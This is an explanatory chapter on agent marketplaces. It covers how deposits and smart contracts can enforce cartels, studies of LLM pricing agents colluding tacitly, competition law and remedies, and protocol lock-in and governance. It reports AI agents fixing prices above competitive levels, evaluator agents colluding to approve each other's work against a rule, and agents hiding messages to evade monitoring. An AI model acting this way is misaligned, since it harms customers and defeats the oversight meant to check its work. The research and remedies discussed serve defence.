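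Agents can avoid the guesswork by using a common template that fixes the price rule and the penalties. Whoever writes the template influences how the $80 gain is divided. Splitting it equally would set a price of $100 on this job, but this works only if both sides reveal their true costs and values, and each can get a better price by misreporting them.

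## How the same tools can support collusion

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of people or agents outside the group. Sellers that collude to keep prices high form a cartel. Two providers can use a standard template to agree on a high price as easily as a client and a provider can use it to agree on a fair one. A deposit makes a promise costly to break, even when keeping it harms others.

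The symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma fits two competing sellers if cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting.

| | B keeps its price high | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its price high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A undercuts | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are the same as before, but the customers who pay the high price do not appear in the table. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by undercutting. If each seller locks up a deposit *D* and forfeits it with probability *q* after undercutting, neither gains by undercutting when *qD* ≥ 1. The escrow deposit kept a provider honest in the same way.

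Suppose two providers in the data-cleaning market each have costs of $60 per job, and two clients a week will pay up to $140 each. Competition would push the price towards $60. If the providers agree on $130, each serves one client and earns $70, and each client keeps $10 of the $80 gain from the trade instead of nearly all of it. A provider that offers $129 instead can win both clients and earn $138, which is $68 more. A deposit of $68 prevents this if the provider is certain to lose it, but the deposit has to be $680 if the other provider notices only one price cut in ten.

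Ordinary cartels struggle to detect and punish cheating, because members can grant secret discounts and courts won't enforce an illegal agreement. If jobs run through escrow contracts on a public blockchain, anyone can see the price of each job. The cartel's own contract can read that price and pay the cheat's deposit to the other members without a court, which brings *q* close to 1. The oracle problem limits cartels too, because the contract can't detect when a provider charges $130 on the blockchain and hands back $20 through another channel, or does extra work for the same price.

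### What each tool could do for a cartel

Most of the tools for honest trade have an obvious use here:

- **Escrow** holds the members' deposits and pays them out when somebody undercuts.
- **Reputation records** mark the sellers that broke ranks, so that other members can refuse to work with them.
- **Readable code** lets each seller confirm that the other's program will charge $130 before committing to the same price. Tennenholtz's theorem covers such deals, because its conditions concern only the players' payoffs and leave out the customers.
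- **Mediators** can set every member's price, and attestation can show that each member runs the agreed pricing program.

The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an argument that cartels on blockchains deserve more concern than algorithms that learn to collude, because a smart contract can record and punish a sale below the agreed price, and no member can change the rules afterwards. It also covers Schrepel's *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019), which discusses contracts that force out a disloyal member and contracts that manage a company's exit from a cartel. The review classes both arguments as informal reasoning, so they show what a cartel could do but not how often cartels do it.

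### Shared ledgers help newcomers and cartels

*Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2017; final version 2019) models both effects of a shared ledger. Buyers in the model know that two established sellers deliver, but can't tell whether a newcomer will. In each period, the buyers either turn up as a group or stay away. Each seller sees only its own customers, not the other sellers' prices or sales.

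Without a ledger, buyers' fear of fraud keeps the newcomer out. The established sellers can collude, but when one has no customers in a period, it doesn't know whether buyers stayed away or its rival undercut it. To deter cheating, the sellers have to start price wars after such periods, sometimes even when nobody cheated. If buyers stay away 30% of the time and every period without customers triggers a price war, the first false alarm comes after 3.3 periods on average.

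Smart contracts help the newcomer enter the market by letting it offer a price that depends on delivery, which a fraudulent seller could not afford to do. The extra competition helps buyers. But if the sellers also maintain the ledger, they can see total sales. A seller that had no customers in a period with recorded sales then knows that its rival broke the collusive agreement, so price wars no longer start by mistake and collusion is easier to sustain. Cong and He found that a private ledger among the established sellers never makes collusion harder. When new sellers can also enter, the range of possible outcomes widens, and buyers may end up better or worse off.

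Their suggested remedy is to keep the record-keepers separate from the sellers. That could work for a private ledger among banks, but it would do little on an open blockchain, where sellers can read the records without maintaining them. The benefit to newcomers also depends on whether the contract can verify that the seller delivered.

### Contracts that undo other contracts

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses three smart contracts to show that deposits can also break up collusion. A client gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. This costs less than hiring three companies or demanding a cryptographic proof, but the two companies could avoid the work by agreeing on the same wrong answer.

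Suppose each company receives $100 for work that costs it $60, and posts a deposit of $100 with the client.

1. **The Prisoner's contract.** If the answers differ, a trusted third party decides who cheated, and the honest company receives the cheat's deposit minus the cost of the ruling, say $20. If both companies submit the same junk, each earns $100. A company that agrees to this but secretly does the work earns $40 plus $80, or $120, so the pact falls apart.
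2. **The Colluder's contract.** The companies secretly sign a contract of their own and add a second deposit, which a company forfeits if it departs from the agreed answer. If that deposit is above $20, betrayal pays less than $100 and the pact holds. The company that proposes the pact can also offer the other a bribe to join.
3. **The Traitor's contract.** The client promises to forgive and reward one company that reports the pact. The informer still submits the agreed junk, so it keeps its deposit under the Colluder's contract. Each company now expects the other to join any pact and then report it, so neither proposes one.

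Dong and colleagues proved that honesty is the only equilibrium (in a stricter sense than Nash's) if the companies are rational and the third party is reliable. Each contract cost less than $1 to run on Ethereum. But the scheme needs a task with one correct output, which rules out much of the data-cleaning job. Colluders might also try to penalise informers, but their contract would have to detect a confidential report.

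Attackers can also use contracts to bribe groups that vote, such as the jurors in an escrow dispute or a blockchain's validators, the computers that decide which transactions to accept. The attacker publishes a contract that pays participants to follow its instructions. If their actions are public, the contract can check them and pay automatically, so the briber and the bribed don't need to trust each other. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) analyses a version in which participants also post a deposit when they join, and proves that if the deposit is large enough, no participant gains by disobeying the contract afterwards. Secret ballots make this bribery harder because voters can't prove how they voted, but secrecy also makes it harder to hold a bad juror to account.

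### Early experiments with pricing agents

Sellers' agents may not need a contract to keep prices high. Most experiments on this use a market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020. Two firms sell similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. They set their prices simultaneously in every period and exchange no messages. If firm *i* charges *p*ᵢ, its share of the potential customers is

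*s*ᵢ = exp((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 accounts for customers who buy nothing. The Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 22 at the Nash price and 34 at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 41, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers often report prices on an index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

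Calvano's firms used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The algorithms learned to charge more than the Nash price and to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then raising them again. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran Q-learners in the same game and measured a price index of 0.73. But Q-learners need long training in each market, and competitors can easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

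Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in 42 runs of 300 periods each. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and never mentioned collusion or retaliation. Prices rose above the Nash level under both prompts. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt included a warning not to "undermine profitability", and prices were lower when it included a reminder that lower prices increase sales.

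Fish and colleagues then rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose substantially, so fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, was one cause of the high prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

### What newer models do

The number of sellers and the differences between them can matter as much as the prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1 in a similar market.

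| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An agent that can't see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect undercutting, so its threat to punish it is weak. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner also limited collusion, keeping prices within 2% to 8% of the competitive level. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not limit collusion, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

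But four sellers are not always enough to protect customers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran four-seller markets for 200 periods using the cheapest models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek's model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general, although sellers colluded less in markets with one seller of each kind than in the average single-model market.

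In the mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three colluding models, because the others charged slightly less. This is awkward for competition law because the firm whose agent raises prices may not be the one that profits.

Other researchers have found similar restraint when agents choose quantities. In a Cournot game, sellers decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini agents play a version in which an agent producing *x* earns *x*(15 − *X*), where *X* is total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75 without exchanging messages.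 When the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its own output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first agent cut back.

With more than two agents, cooperation failed when each agent saw only the total output, even though it could calculate its own profit from that total. The prompts may have encouraged cooperation. In a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues told the agents to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. Agents told only to maximise total profit changed their actions slowly. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models can collude silently than that they will do so without being told to.

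#### Messages and contracts

A message channel makes coordination easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers that could message each other tried to coordinate more often and asked for prices above the competitive level. Sellers without the channel stopped asking for such prices after the first ten rounds. Over 30 rounds, however, the sellers with the channel made less total profit than those without it, although they turned more of their high asking prices into profit towards the end.

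CoopEval offers indirect evidence that agents could use binding contracts to fix prices. Contracts raised average payoffs across its games more than any other mechanism did. In one of those games, the Traveler's Dilemma, cooperation between the two sellers would be a cartel if real customers paid their prices, although the models were not trying to harm anyone.

### High prices without enforcement

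A cartel lasts only if its members expect to lose by undercutting. To test whether pricing agents punish undercutting, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the two markets. A rival that only maximises its current profit would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of the cut, so a rival that is punishing the cut has to lower its price by more than that.

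Of the nine untrained language-model agents they tested this way, only GPT-5.2 did so. It matched the cut in full, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most of the others followed rules that ignored the market. For example, Qwen3-8B's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when the researchers multiplied every price in the market by ten, a change of units that should make no difference. Similarly, Lee found that Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

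Prices and profits alone don't show whether an agent will punish a rival for undercutting it. Tran and Yu trained some copies of a small model against a rival that matched their price and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. The first group learned to keep prices high without punishing rivals, while some of the second group learned to match price cuts. When the researchers paired agents with their own copies, both groups could earn the same cartel profits, but only the second could defend those profits against undercutting, which it did in four of nine training runs.

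High prices are fragile when no seller punishes undercutting, because a newcomer can charge less without starting a price war. A deposit contract would supply that punishment. Commitment devices combined with pricing agents are therefore more worrying than the pricing experiments alone suggest, although none of these studies tested the combination.

Real markets also provide some evidence, mostly from simpler software. In a 2024 study cited by Lee, Assad and colleagues found that margins in local duopolies of German petrol stations rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

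### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms. Two sellers that sign a cartel contract have made an agreement, even if the contract is written as code. If two agents raise prices without communicating, there may be no agreement to prosecute, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

A cartel contract that agents sign without their principals' knowledge falls between these cases. The principals would probably have trouble disowning it, since contract law already binds them to orders that no human reviewed. Authorities are also unlikely to accept ignorance as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

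Most of the recent cases and rules concern shared pricing software. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and from training its models on data less than a year old. Keppo and colleagues say their result on unequal data access supports the theory behind the case.

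In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by independently licensing the same pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them.

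Two sellers that happen to use the same language model look more like the Las Vegas hotels than like RealPage's customers. Limits on private data would also do little about agents that read each other's prices on a public blockchain.

### Remedies and their costs

Telling agents not to collude helps less than changing what they earn. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and tests three remedies. The table gives the average price index under each of the two original prompts.

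| Remedy | Prompt that stresses profitability | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| A warning that somebody monitors the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| An extra seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

To represent expected damages, the software subtracted *φX* from each firm's profit, where *φ* is the chance of detection and *X* is the firm's accumulated overcharge. The agents saw only the lower profit. A real regulator would first have to estimate the competitive price, which requires data on costs and demand. Adding a seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect came from ordinary competition, and someone would have to run the extra seller. Garra ran each combination only seven times, with one model.

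*Institutional AI* (2026) tested public, enforced rules in Cournot markets. According to Lee, external enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not, which supports the same ranking.

#### Limiting what agents can see

Sellers can't punish price cuts they don't notice. A marketplace could hide individual sales from sellers, publish only totals, or delay publication. Results from Keppo and from Yao suggest this would weaken collusion. Duclaux and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their work on partly readable programs.

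Secrecy also hurts customers. Clients compare prices, newcomers study the market before entering, and reputation systems need evidence of real sales. A seller can pose as a client to get a rival's quote. Hiding completed sales is therefore more practical than hiding offers, though still difficult on a public blockchain.

#### Logs, tests and certificates

Regulators could require companies to keep logs of their agents' prices, messages and plans. Plans alone are weak evidence. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which Reid and colleagues list as a way to evade monitoring.

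A regulator would learn more by rerunning a saved copy of the market and forcing a price cut, though exact reruns are difficult with commercial models. In Tran and Yu's checks, two unaltered copies gave the same answers in 94% to 98% of calls when the researchers ran the model themselves, but in only 23% to 45% when they used OpenAI's service. These differences add noise, so a regulator would need more tests. The logs would also contain trade secrets, and a leak to competitors could make collusion easier.

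*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. In its experiments, even a model with 7 billion parameters colluded silently, although its prices started near the competitive level. Certifying one model at a time could miss problems, because Lee's markets with a mix of models did not behave like an average of the single-model markets.

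#### Leniency and banned terms

Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member that confesses, and Dong's Traitor's contract applies the same idea in code. Leniency gives each member a reason to fear that another will confess first, and a cartel's contract has trouble punishing a confession it can't detect. But if a company's agent joined a cartel on its own, the company has to find the contract before it can report the cartel, which is another reason to keep logs.

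Authorities or marketplaces could also ban certain terms, such as a penalty for lowering a price, and a library of standard templates could leave them out. A ban that is too broad would prohibit useful contracts, including a promise to match a competitor's lower price. Sellers could also split a forbidden term between two contracts that look harmless separately, and on an open blockchain nobody can stop them from deploying either one.

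#### Agents that have already colluded

Replacing one colluding agent may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work, much as an evaluator does in escrow. A rule let agents approve work only after reading their partner's complete log, but the log was always too long to send through the message channel. The reward usually favoured approval, and many pairs learned to approve each other's work despite the rule.

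Established pairs that were told the reward had stopped still approved each other's work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the reward continued and a new agent running a different model replaced one member, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion but also erased everything else they had learned. Enlarging the channel so that complete logs could pass through also ended it, and the agents then rejected nearly all the faulty work that the researchers had planted.

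These agents broke a rule that prevented them from approving even good work. That is less serious than fixing prices, and a pilot in a pricing market gave no usable result. Escrow systems should give evaluators the evidence that the rules require them to check.

### Whether transparency helps the authorities more

The public records that help a cartel watch its members also help investigators. A contract that confiscates the deposit of any provider charging less than $130 is direct evidence of an agreement, and so is each payout. Members cannot delete the contract later, and clients and newcomers can read it too. A sensible cartel might therefore avoid making such a contract public.

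Cartel members can conceal their collusion by using anonymous accounts, a private ledger or secure hardware that hides the contract's code. If their agents keep prices high without a contract, public records show the prices but not whether collusion or high costs caused them.

Authorities also act far more slowly than software. A smart contract could confiscate a deposit within minutes of a price cut, whereas the Justice Department reached the proposed settlement with RealPage 15 months after suing it in August 2024.

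## How shared protocols can become hard to leave

Agents can stay with a protocol that all of them would prefer to leave, because each would lose by leaving alone. Economists call this lock-in. It differs from a cartel, whose members stay because they profit, and it requires no agreement or penalty. A good protocol is more likely to cause lock-in than a poor one because more agents join it.

### The cost of moving first

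Suppose an agent can reach 10,000 counterparties through a protocol and gets one cent of value from each, so the protocol is worth $100 to it. A rival protocol is $50 better in itself, perhaps because its fees are lower, but nobody uses it yet. An agent that switches alone gives up $100 to gain $50. If everyone switched together, each agent would keep its counterparties and gain $50, for a total of about $500,000.

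Everyone staying and everyone moving are both Nash equilibria. Once *n* agents have moved, the old protocol is worth $100 minus *n* cents to the next agent, and the new one is worth $50 plus *n* cents. Moving is better when *n* is above 2,500, so the new protocol needs a quarter of the users before the rest will follow on their own. A sponsor could bring in that first quarter by covering their losses. The first mover loses $50, the 1,001st loses $30 and the 2,500th loses almost nothing, so the sponsor would pay about $62,500 in total. A rich company could afford that, but a small agent that wants to leave could not.

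The example relies on network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that the outcome can depend on expectations, since buyers who expect a network to grow join it and make it grow. They also found that companies with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with rivals', even when compatibility would benefit society. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) added the role of chance. In Arthur's model, people with different tastes choose between two technologies in random order, and each choice makes the chosen technology more attractive to the next person. By chance, one technology can get so far ahead early on that everyone chooses it from then on, even if the other would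 have served them better in the long run.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how TCP/IP became hard to replace. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, switched to TCP/IP by permanently disabling its old protocol on January 1, 1983, so everybody had to move at once. Governments and large manufacturers later backed a replacement called OSI. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing the OSI standards were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. OSI failed partly because so many people already used TCP/IP, but also because it was very complex.

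Agents have an advantage over the users in the example because software can support two protocols at once. An agent that adds the rival for $5 and keeps the old protocol risks $5 instead of $100. Language models also make the extra code less work to write. This weakens lock-in that comes from the number of users alone, but an agent can't duplicate everything it depends on.

### Protocols that are hard to change

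Having many users can also make a protocol hard to repair. MCP, which connects agents to tools, had more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after its launch. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed a weakness in how MCP software starts a server on the user's own machine. The software passes a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the file can run any program. One proposed repair would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have broken how every existing server of this type launches. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings file is trustworthy, and left the safeguards to application developers. The repair becomes more disruptive with every server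 that developers add. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure whether this has already made MCP less secure.

### Records that stay behind

A provider that leaves a marketplace may be unable to take its reputation with it. ERC-8004 has one set of registries on each blockchain, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that an agent's identifier includes the blockchain and the registry's address. A provider with 500 good ratings on Base therefore starts with none on Ethereum. By September 2026, Shen and colleagues had counted 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains.

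These records are public, so they are only partly separate. The provider can sign a message with the keys of both identities to show that it controls both, and a client on Ethereum can then read the ratings on Base. A private marketplace can prevent this by not publishing its ratings.

In the earlier reputation model, leaving such a marketplace and starting over elsewhere, with two idle periods, costs the data-cleaning provider $76. A permanent fee increase of $1 per job costs it $10 in present value. The marketplace can therefore raise its fee by up to $7.60 per job before the provider gains by leaving. If the provider could take its record to an equally good competitor, any increase would give it a reason to leave.

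### Companies at the narrow points

Some services stand between large numbers of buyers and sellers, such as the facilitators that check and submit payments on x402, which handles small stablecoin payments. Ling and colleagues found that the largest facilitator handled 64% of settlements on Base and 68% on Solana between September 2025 and June 2026. Wang and colleagues collected data on 15 facilitators and found that Coinbase handled about 49% of transactions and 65% of their value.

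Wang and colleagues found that only 6.8% of the 53,576 sellers' servers they observed used more than one facilitator. They call this "strong structural lock-in", which overstates the finding. A seller may use only one facilitator because it doesn't need two, and it can usually switch by directing its software to a different service, since a facilitator never holds the seller's money. Ling and colleagues classify 85% of settlements on Base as payments that accounts made to themselves or within a linked group, so most of the traffic is not ordinary trade. Among the 624 recipients in Coinbase's catalogue that had ever received a payment, median lifetime revenue was $3.96, so the typical seller has little to lose by leaving.

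High volume may not keep users from leaving either. Monthly payments through the x402 contract that Shen and colleagues followed fell by more than 99% between March and August 2026. From February onward, the contract never had more than 47 recipients in a month.

Other parts of the system are harder to replace. Coinbase runs the main catalogue where agents look for x402 sellers, and a seller that leaves it may lose customers even if its payments still work. Most x402 payments use USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens in any account.

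Large shopping and messaging platforms have more power because they already have the customers. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant gives some protection to agents that work through a customer's account. An agent that needs the platform's business interface is in a weaker position, because the customer's permission is not enough. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut competing AI chatbots out of WhatsApp's business service.

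### Contracts that nobody can change

A client can trust an escrow contract run by strangers if nobody can alter it after the client deposits $100. But this also makes mistakes in the contract permanent. In November 2017, a user took control of code shared by several hundred Parity wallets on Ethereum and deleted it, apparently by accident. The wallets depended on that code at a fixed address, so their owners lost access to about 514,000 ether.

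Many developers therefore keep a way to change their contracts. Each method gives somebody the power to break the contract's promises.

| Arrangement | Who can break the promise | What protects users | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | Nobody | The code stays as published | Errors stay too |
| Immediate changes | The administrator, or a thief with its key | Only the administrator's honesty and security | A new version can take the deposits |
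| Changes after a delay | The administrator, once the delay ends | Users can see the change and leave first | Urgent repairs have to wait |
| Changes by vote | Whoever controls enough votes | The cost of winning the vote | A majority can take a minority's money |
| Emergency stop | Whoever holds the switch, by blocking payments | The switch cannot redirect money | Deadlines can pass during the stop |

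A delay between announcing a code change and applying it works only if it is longer than the jobs it protects. With a seven-day delay and a five-day limit on jobs, every job funded before the announcement can finish under the old code. If a job lasts 30 days, the administrator can announce a change on the first day and apply it on the eighth, while the client's $100 is still locked.

Attackers can take control of a protocol's votes if they can buy or borrow enough of them. In April 2022, an attacker used a loan that lasted for a single transaction to pass a proposal that emptied the reserves of Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. The project lost about $182 million. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have blocked that method, but an attacker could still have bought votes in advance.

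An emergency stop seems safer because it cannot send the money to anyone new. But if it prevents the evaluator from approving a finished table before the job expires, the client can keep the table and claim a refund, just as when an evaluator does nothing. The stop should therefore pause the deadline. It should also end automatically after a few days, or whoever controls it could lock up everyone's money indefinitely and demand a payment to release it.

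Developers can avoid most of these problems by never changing a contract that holds money. Instead, they publish a corrected version at a new address for new jobs, while old jobs finish under the rules both sides accepted. This doesn't recover money already stuck in a faulty contract. It can also divide users and their records between versions, so the improved version may struggle to attract users, as a rival protocol that starts with none would.

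### Who votes and who pays

The main protocols now belong to foundations, whose rules determine who can change them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, has eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board and one of the technical committee. All gold members share a single board seat, while silver and associate members have none. According to the foundation's *Members* page, a platinum place costs $350,000, but none is available because the charter caps the number at eight.

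Bucknall and colleagues found two unusual features in that charter. The first is the cap, which two similar bodies, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation, do not have. The second is that platinum members that contributed projects (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, as Bucknall and colleagues read it) can each veto changes to the charter, a higher cap and new projects for the first three years. MCP's own rules concentrate power further. Its two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, have ultimate authority over the protocol, and are the only people who can propose changes to how it is governed. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

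Anyone can contribute to MCP, and the Agentic AI Foundation records its technical committee's meetings and lets anyone observe them. But even for paying members, the route from wanting to contribute to actually contributing had been unclear, as Pineda (2026) acknowledges in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's own site.

The x402 Foundation is more open to new companies. Under the charter in the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a premier member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one board member. The charter allows up to 20 premier members, but the board can vote to raise that limit. General members pay $25,000 to $75,000, depending on size, and share one representative, whom the board selects. The Linux Foundation lists 17 premier members, including Coinbase, Circle, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, and 18 general members.

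If every premier member fills its seat, the board has 18 votes. Half of them make a quorum, so five votes can decide an ordinary matter at a meeting where only nine are present. Changing the charter takes 12 votes and the Linux Foundation's approval. The board controls the budget and can set up programmes that test whether products conform to the protocol. It has no power over the technical direction of x402, which a separate charter covers.

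| | Who decides | Price of a seat | How participants can replace the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Board, almost entirely platinum members | $350,000, none available | No procedure for the wider community |
| MCP | Two lead maintainers | Not for sale | No procedure |
| x402 Foundation | Board, almost entirely premier members | $200,000 a year | Premier members choose their own representatives |
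| ERC-8004 | Rough consensus, without formal votes | Free | No elected leaders, but anyone can deploy an alternative |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Rough consensus in open groups | No membership | A randomly drawn committee appoints leaders, and another can remove them |

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols, holds its leaders to account without selling seats. Entry is free, but influence is unequal. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and one analysis found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft standards in the 2010s.

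*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared public discussions of ERC-8004, which has no corporate board, with those of A2A before it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. On a scale of how unequally participants were connected, where 0 means equal and values near 1 mean that a few people dominate, ERC-8004 scored 0.80 and A2A 0.78. The top three contributors accounted for 32% of the connections around ERC-8004 and 15% around A2A. The ERC-8004 sample had only 142 posts and comments, compared with 4,181 for A2A, and the data excluded private company meetings. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a standard without a corporate board will avoid a dominant group.

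### Whether open governance prevents lock-in

Coinbase's *x402 Foundation* page claims that open, vendor-neutral governance keeps the payment layer "free of lock-in to any one provider". The claim has some merit, because Coinbase can no longer change x402 alone and any company can run a facilitator. A seller can switch facilitators without requiring its buyers to adopt a new protocol.

However, the claim covers only part of the problem. Open governance does not move a seller's catalogue listing, bring users to a rival that has none or stop Circle from freezing an account. Ling and colleagues' figures on facilitators also don't show whether the new foundation has reduced concentration, because they combine data from before and after the April 2026 handover and end less than three months after it.

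*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that moving protocols to a neutral institution early matters more than how many members the institution has. It also describes agent standards as layers that solve separate problems, such as access to tools, messages between agents and secure transport. If the layers stay separate, users can replace one without giving up the rest, which makes any one protocol easier to leave.

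Users who dislike a foundation's decisions can also copy the open code and develop their own version, known as a fork. Bucknall and colleagues think a fork of MCP is possible in theory but probably unworkable, since many of the companies that could support it already support MCP through the foundation. These companies are the members that could bring over the first 2,500 users in the switching example. If several of them credibly threatened to leave, that might restrain the maintainers, but individual developers cannot make such a threat.

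With concentrated control, a few maintainers can impose an urgent security repair faster than a large committee could, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that this may be necessary. They do not claim that MCP's leaders have abused their position. But if the leaders did, users would have no formal way to remove them.

### How far to separate agents' markets from everyone else's

People who never choose an agent protocol may still feel its effects. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" to mean a group of linked markets in which agents trade, and ask how far it should be separated from the human economy. People can design such an economy, or it can emerge as companies adopt agents. Its boundary can be permeable, so that events inside affect the economy outside, or impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, a large, permeable one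 will emerge by accident.

Tomašev and colleagues argue for separation mainly because fast trading can spread a failure before people can react. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. One option is to give agents their own currency and supervise its conversion into ordinary money. Regulators could also require agents in high-risk sectors to pass tests in a sealed market first. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless. A client could never turn its agent's earnings into wages or customer records.

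No single company controls how permeable the boundary is. A marketplace that isolates its agents may lose business to one that does not, so all marketplaces may stay open even if their operators would prefer a common barrier. Separation could also create lock-in. If agents can convert their currency at only one supervised exchange, its operator can charge them for leaving. The proposal includes no model or experiment to show how much separation is worth that risk.

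Tomašev and colleagues expect stronger agents to have an advantage in bargaining. People with no agent at all might also be disadvantaged, since a shop could offer its best prices only through a protocol they cannot use. Neither foundation's board reserves a seat for such people. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. A similar body would be a start, but individual customers would still need someone to represent them.

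### Making it cheaper to leave

Interoperability duties require a large service to connect with its competitors. In the switching example, if an agent on the new protocol can still reach a share *b* of the old protocol's users, moving alone is worth $50 + $100*b*, compared with $100 for staying. The agent moves without waiting for others once it can reach more than half of those users.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest messaging services to make their basic functions work with those of smaller services that request it. A similar rule could require shopping platforms to admit any agent that a customer has authorised, on the same terms as their own agents. Platforms would still need to be able to demand identification and block fraud, and they could use those powers to keep competitors out. Regulators would also have to decide which functions count as basic,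 and their list could quickly become outdated.

Mandates seem to work better when compliance is easy. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the spread of encrypted websites to free tools, browser warnings, and a US government requirement that its own sites use encryption.

Portable records would let a provider take its job history to a new marketplace. If each client signed its rating, any marketplace could check the signatures. But the provider could leave out bad ratings, so the old marketplace would have to sign a complete list, or at least the total number of jobs. It would also need to remove clients' confidential details. The new marketplace may reasonably give imported ratings less weight because it cannot tell whether the jobs were real. Portability would therefore shorten the provider's two idle periods but not always eliminate them.

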